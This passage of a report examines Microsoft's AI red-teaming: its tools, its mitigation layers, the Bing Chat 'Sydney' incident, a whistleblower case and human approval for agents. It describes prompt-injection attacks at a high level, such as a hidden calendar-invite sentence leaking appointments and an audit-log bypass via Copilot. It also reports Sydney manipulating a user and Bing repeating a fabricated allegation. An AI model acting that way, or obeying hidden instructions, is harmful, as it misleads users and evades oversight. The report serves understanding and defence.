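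The AI Red Teaming Agent was still a preview in 2026, and Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* documentation advises against using preview features for production work. In July the company also released a preview of a way to scan models that run on a user's own device, according to The AI Wire's *Microsoft makes Foundry Local generally available, extends AI Red Teaming Agent* (2026).

The documentation acknowledges that the sensitive data in the tool's tests is synthetic. Because a generative model judges the attacks, it also advises customers to expect some false alarms and review the results before acting on them. The tool imitates only hostile users, so a customer who relied on it alone would have no test for harmful content that ordinary users receive by accident. This is a serious gap, given the AI Red Team's concern for those users.

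PyRIT had reached version 1.2.1 by December 2026. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists human-led testing alongside automated scans, with a browser interface for people who want to explore a system themselves. Rubinlake's *PyRIT* reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September, although such counts normally include automatic installations. In May 2026 Microsoft released Rampart, a tool based on PyRIT that is meant to help developers design safer agents, according to CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft's new red team combo AI agents*.

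### What people still do

The white paper's fifth lesson is that the human element of red-teaming is crucial, in large part because the work requires judgement. A language model may recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content fairly well, but the AI Red Team trusts it less with specialised subjects such as medicine, cybersecurity and chemical weapons. Other cases call for emotional intelligence. The team tested how a chatbot responded to users in distress, including someone grieving and someone who spoke of self-harm. People have to decide what a good reply would be before a program can score those replies, and even then a reply may follow every written rule but hurt the user because it is cold.

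In a 2025 interview that Masters of Scale published, Bird describes PyRIT as a helper that turns a red-teamer's idea into many variants or combines it with other techniques. She says it is perhaps "not quite as clever" as Microsoft's experts but "pretty good because we can use it every day". She adds that even she can break a system with it, and that she can use it to get started when she doesn't want to wake the red-teamers in the middle of the night.

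## What happens to the findings, and has it made products safer?

Finding faults in a system, by hand or with PyRIT, doesn't improve it until someone fixes them. At Microsoft, the people who find faults usually don't fix them, so a finding has to pass through several teams before a product changes. The company has published a good deal about this process, but much less about how much safer its products are as a result.

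### From finding to release

In *Being Responsible with Generative AI*, an episode of Microsoft's AI Show, Juarez and Bird divide the work into four stages: identify, measure, mitigate and operate. Red-teaming belongs mainly to the identify stage, which takes up less than three minutes of the 50-minute episode, while mitigation takes up more than 18. Microsoft's corporate reports describe roughly the same work as map, measure and manage, terms that come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

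The AI Red Team gets new models before anyone else at the company. It might discover, for example, that a sentence hidden in a calendar invitation can make a model reveal the user's other appointments. The measurement team that Ray describes would then estimate how serious the problem is and how often it happens. The product's engineers would add a filter or restrict what the model may read, and somebody would run the tests again. The company then releases the product to a small group, watches what goes wrong and keeps a way to withdraw it. In its first transparency report, in May 2024, Microsoft said it releases products in phases because some risks emerge only during use.

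For applications it considers high-risk, Microsoft uses red-teamers who are independent of the product team. According to its statement for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the central AI Red Team tests the highest-risk systems. Independent testers can report bad news without having a launch of their own to protect, but they depend on the product team to fix what they find. The main check on that team is a review before release, in which other staff look for missing tests and mitigations. Findings can also change the company's rules, and Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists red-team operations among the sources of new internal policy.

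Bird wants red-teamers involved early because repairs take time. In her Masters of Scale interview, she called bringing in responsible-AI staff at the end "the anti-pattern". She argued that safety work seems to slow a launch because companies leave it until last, and that designing safeguards alongside the product can avoid the delay. This is persuasive for faults that engineers know how to fix. If testers find a serious fault that nobody can fix yet, early access gives the company more warning, but it must still choose between keeping the launch date and waiting for a repair.

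### How many products get an expert?

Bird's estimate that Microsoft ships thousands of AI features a year, most of them without an expert alongside, fits the company's own figures. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The AI Red Team carried out 100-odd operations in 2025, roughly one for every 25 reviews, though the two periods overlap by only six months and one operation may cover several products.

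The most important models get more attention. In 2024, according to DIGIT, the red team tested every major model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every new release of Phi, its family of small models. The company also carries out "Sensitive Use" reviews of systems that could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. It handled more than 450 of these reviews in the year to June 2026.

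For a routine release, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software selects the requirements that apply. This is a sensible way to handle 2,500 cases, but a feature that looks ordinary on the form may turn out not to be. Microsoft has added quality checks to make the selection more reliable.

Testing changed MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft launched in autumn 2025. Testers first attacked the raw model and got a limited number of harmful pictures from it. Engineers then switched on filters for requests and pictures, and added more detectors after another round of hostile prompts. A final check on child safety found that the model may draw children even when a request doesn't mention them, such as a request for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures too. Microsoft describes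 the remaining failures as rare and mostly ambiguous but gives no rates, so outsiders can't judge how much safer the product became.

Microsoft's accounts of MAI-Image, the office agent Copilot Cowork and the medical assistant Copilot Health describe changes and gradual releases, but no postponed launch. When the host of Pioneers of AI asked whether Microsoft had ever withdrawn a product over its responsible-AI standards, Bird cited facial recognition. The company retired features that guessed people's gender or emotions, because a smile doesn't prove that someone is happy. But those features were already on the market, and Bird attributes the change to outside research and a later review of existing products, and doesn't credit red-teaming.

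### Why Microsoft uses several layers

An attacker can often get around a single fix by rewording a request, so Microsoft adds mitigations at several points. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or remove harmful material from its training data. A separate filter, Prompt Shields, checks text before it reaches the model. One version looks for jailbreaks and another for indirect attacks.

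The system message adds another layer. Microsoft reported in the March 2024 post under Bird's name that even small changes to it can greatly affect safety. The interface can show sources so that users can check an answer. After release, developers can monitor how many requests the filters have blocked, what kind they were and which users keep sending them.

Some of these measures offer more protection than others. Microsoft (2025) divides defences against hidden instructions into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Prompt Shields is probabilistic, because it makes a successful attack less likely but will miss some. Blocking a known route for data to leave the system is deterministic, because it closes that route whatever the attacker writes. Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) therefore recommends treating all text from untrusted sources as potentially hostile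 and limiting what the model can access.

Adding layers helps most when they fail on different attacks. Suppose a filter misses 10 per cent of attacks and the model, on its own, fails on 10 per cent. If these failures are unrelated, one attack in 100 succeeds (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If both fail on the same attacks, one in ten succeeds and the filter adds no protection. Engineers who build every layer from the same list of known failures risk ending up closer to the second result.

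### Bing Chat

In August 2023, Microsoft presented Bing Chat as an example of thorough testing, citing hundreds of hours of expert probing before release and writing that the findings had led to measurements and mitigations. That total could still mean little time per tester, since 500 hours divided among 50 people, for example, would be ten hours each.

Soon after the launch, users who asked the chatbot 15 or more questions in one conversation met a character called Sydney, whose messages declared love and urged the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. By 18 February, OpenAI and Microsoft were trying to reassure the public, according to Mollman (2023) in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*. Microsoft capped the length of conversations and later relaxed the limits, according to Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about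 putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early*. Mikhail Parakhin, the Bing executive, said the early limits were five turns per conversation and 50 requests a day.

Parakhin admitted on Twitter that the problem was "a genuine surprise". He wrote that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without one such complaint, and that his team had focused on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues. Most people exchanged only one to three messages with the chatbot. In longer conversations, the model could confuse its own messages with the user's and start predicting the user's next message instead of replying, so arguments tended to continue.

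The quiet year was weak evidence of safety, because Parakhin also said that the first version used an older model and the new one used OpenAI's best. Later in 2023 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to train the model further before putting it into Bing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* recounts that Microsoft went ahead and that early users' experiences bore out the warning. If the Journal was right, Microsoft had reason to expect bizarre answers in general, although how they arose may still have surprised Parakhin.

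The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's Red Teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* calls Bing Chat an odd example of extensive red-teaming and accuses Microsoft of intentionally releasing an unsafe version. The first criticism is fair, but the second goes further than the evidence, which suggests that Microsoft took a risk after being warned but not that it knew what would happen.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, drew a more useful lesson from Bird's launch talk. He argued that filters built from simulated conversations catch only the failures their makers anticipated. A filter for violence and hatred, for example, lets a declaration of love through. He also thought a simulated attacker would almost never invent a really new jailbreak, whereas anyone can copy one that a user has posted online. That was a fair judgement of the models of 2023, though not of today's.

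The Sydney episode supports Branwen's argument about filters, but it doesn't show that red-teaming is useless, because human red-teamers are supposed to look for failures that aren't on anyone's list. Parakhin's account suggests that Bing's testers spent too little time on long conversations. Branwen also suspected that Microsoft had skipped training based on people's ratings of answers, but he inferred this partly from Bird's failure to mention it, which is weak evidence.

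In the August 2023 CTech interview, Bird answered criticism of the launch. She said that the technology had not been fully tested before users got it, and that her team had expected to adapt quickly. Every day they studied examples that users had shared, looked for a pattern and adjusted the system, for instance by changing its system message. She said she was "very happy with the outcome".

This reply is an admission that the public did part of the testing. It also makes the case for release depend on quick repairs, which work better for some harms than for others. Microsoft can shorten conversations after a chatbot has embarrassed it, but it can't easily undo a false accusation. The interviewer raised the case of Jonathan Turley, a law professor against whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual-harassment allegation. Bing repeated the allegation and cited Turley's column about the false claim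 as a source. Bird replied that the system still made mistakes and that her team was working to reduce them.

When asked about Sydney, Bird said Microsoft was still working with researchers and linguists to determine when humanlike behaviour crosses a line. Without that line, nobody could have measured how often Bing crossed it. Microsoft's 2026 report describes a new Sensitive Interactions Policy that requires product teams to prevent humanlike behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement. The company doesn't connect the policy with Sydney, but a similar one could have helped Bing's testers. By August 2023, the red team's recommendations already included limiting drift in long conversations. Both measures are improvements, though users discovered the problem first.

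### When an employee raises the alarm

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board that the tool produced violent and sexualised images, and that the company had not acted on warnings he had been giving internally since December. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. Microsoft replied that it appreciated employees' efforts to test its technology and had internal channels for investigating their concerns.

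Within days, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts Jones had complained about, though users may still be able to get the same harmful pictures by wording their requests differently. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the changes after his internal reports had failed to, although Microsoft may already have been working on them. Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, according to its 2026 report, which would help employees in Jones's position if managers act on what they hear.

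### Agents and human approval

Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft made generally available in June 2026, sends emails, schedules meetings and does other tasks in a user's Microsoft 365 account. Because it can act for the user, it went through a Sensitive Use review. The reviewers, working with the AI Red Team, identified jailbreaks, hidden instructions, harmful content and inaccuracy as the main risks. The product team tested for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork can now access only what its user can access, flags suspected hidden instructions, and asks for approval before it sends or changes anything.

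Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" in the tests but gives no figures. The approval rule also exempts actions that users permitted in their original instructions. This saves people from approving the same meeting twice, but someone who tells Cowork to answer all routine email may have approved a harmful message in advance.

In another recent case, outside researchers found a fault that Microsoft's own testing had apparently missed. An attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the audit log, which administrators use to see who has done what. Customers were already using the product by the time Microsoft repaired the log. Microsoft also searched more than 90 million security records that it kept elsewhere and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault.

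In 2025 Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28 per cent of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13 per cent as harm derived from AI. These figures show how much testing continues after release, but not whether products are becoming safer, because more people may be looking for faults.

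Agents also weaken human review, a safeguard that chatbots have relied on. Bird told Pioneers of AI that many systems still use people as "a key mitigation", because someone reads each answer before acting on it. People want agents so they can avoid that work. Attackers also gain new openings, because hidden instructions can arrive through any tool the agent uses. An agent may also stray from its task without being attacked.

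Bird still wants people to be in control, but says that having them check every output "would defeat the point with automation". She would have people oversee development and testing, and automated checks keep the agent on task. The agent would also have to ask the user or an administrator before doing anything particularly high-stakes. In October 2026, Microsoft announced tools that assess each agent's risk and can stop it from making changes, require human intervention or shut it down (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*).

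Bird worries that if the display is confusing or overwhelming, users will approve an agent's actions without reading them, as they do with software licences and cookie notices. She also wants users to see what went wrong and how much it matters, so that they can correct the agent next time. Microsoft has released an experimental interface, Magentic-UI, that researchers can use to test which designs help people understand what an agent is doing.
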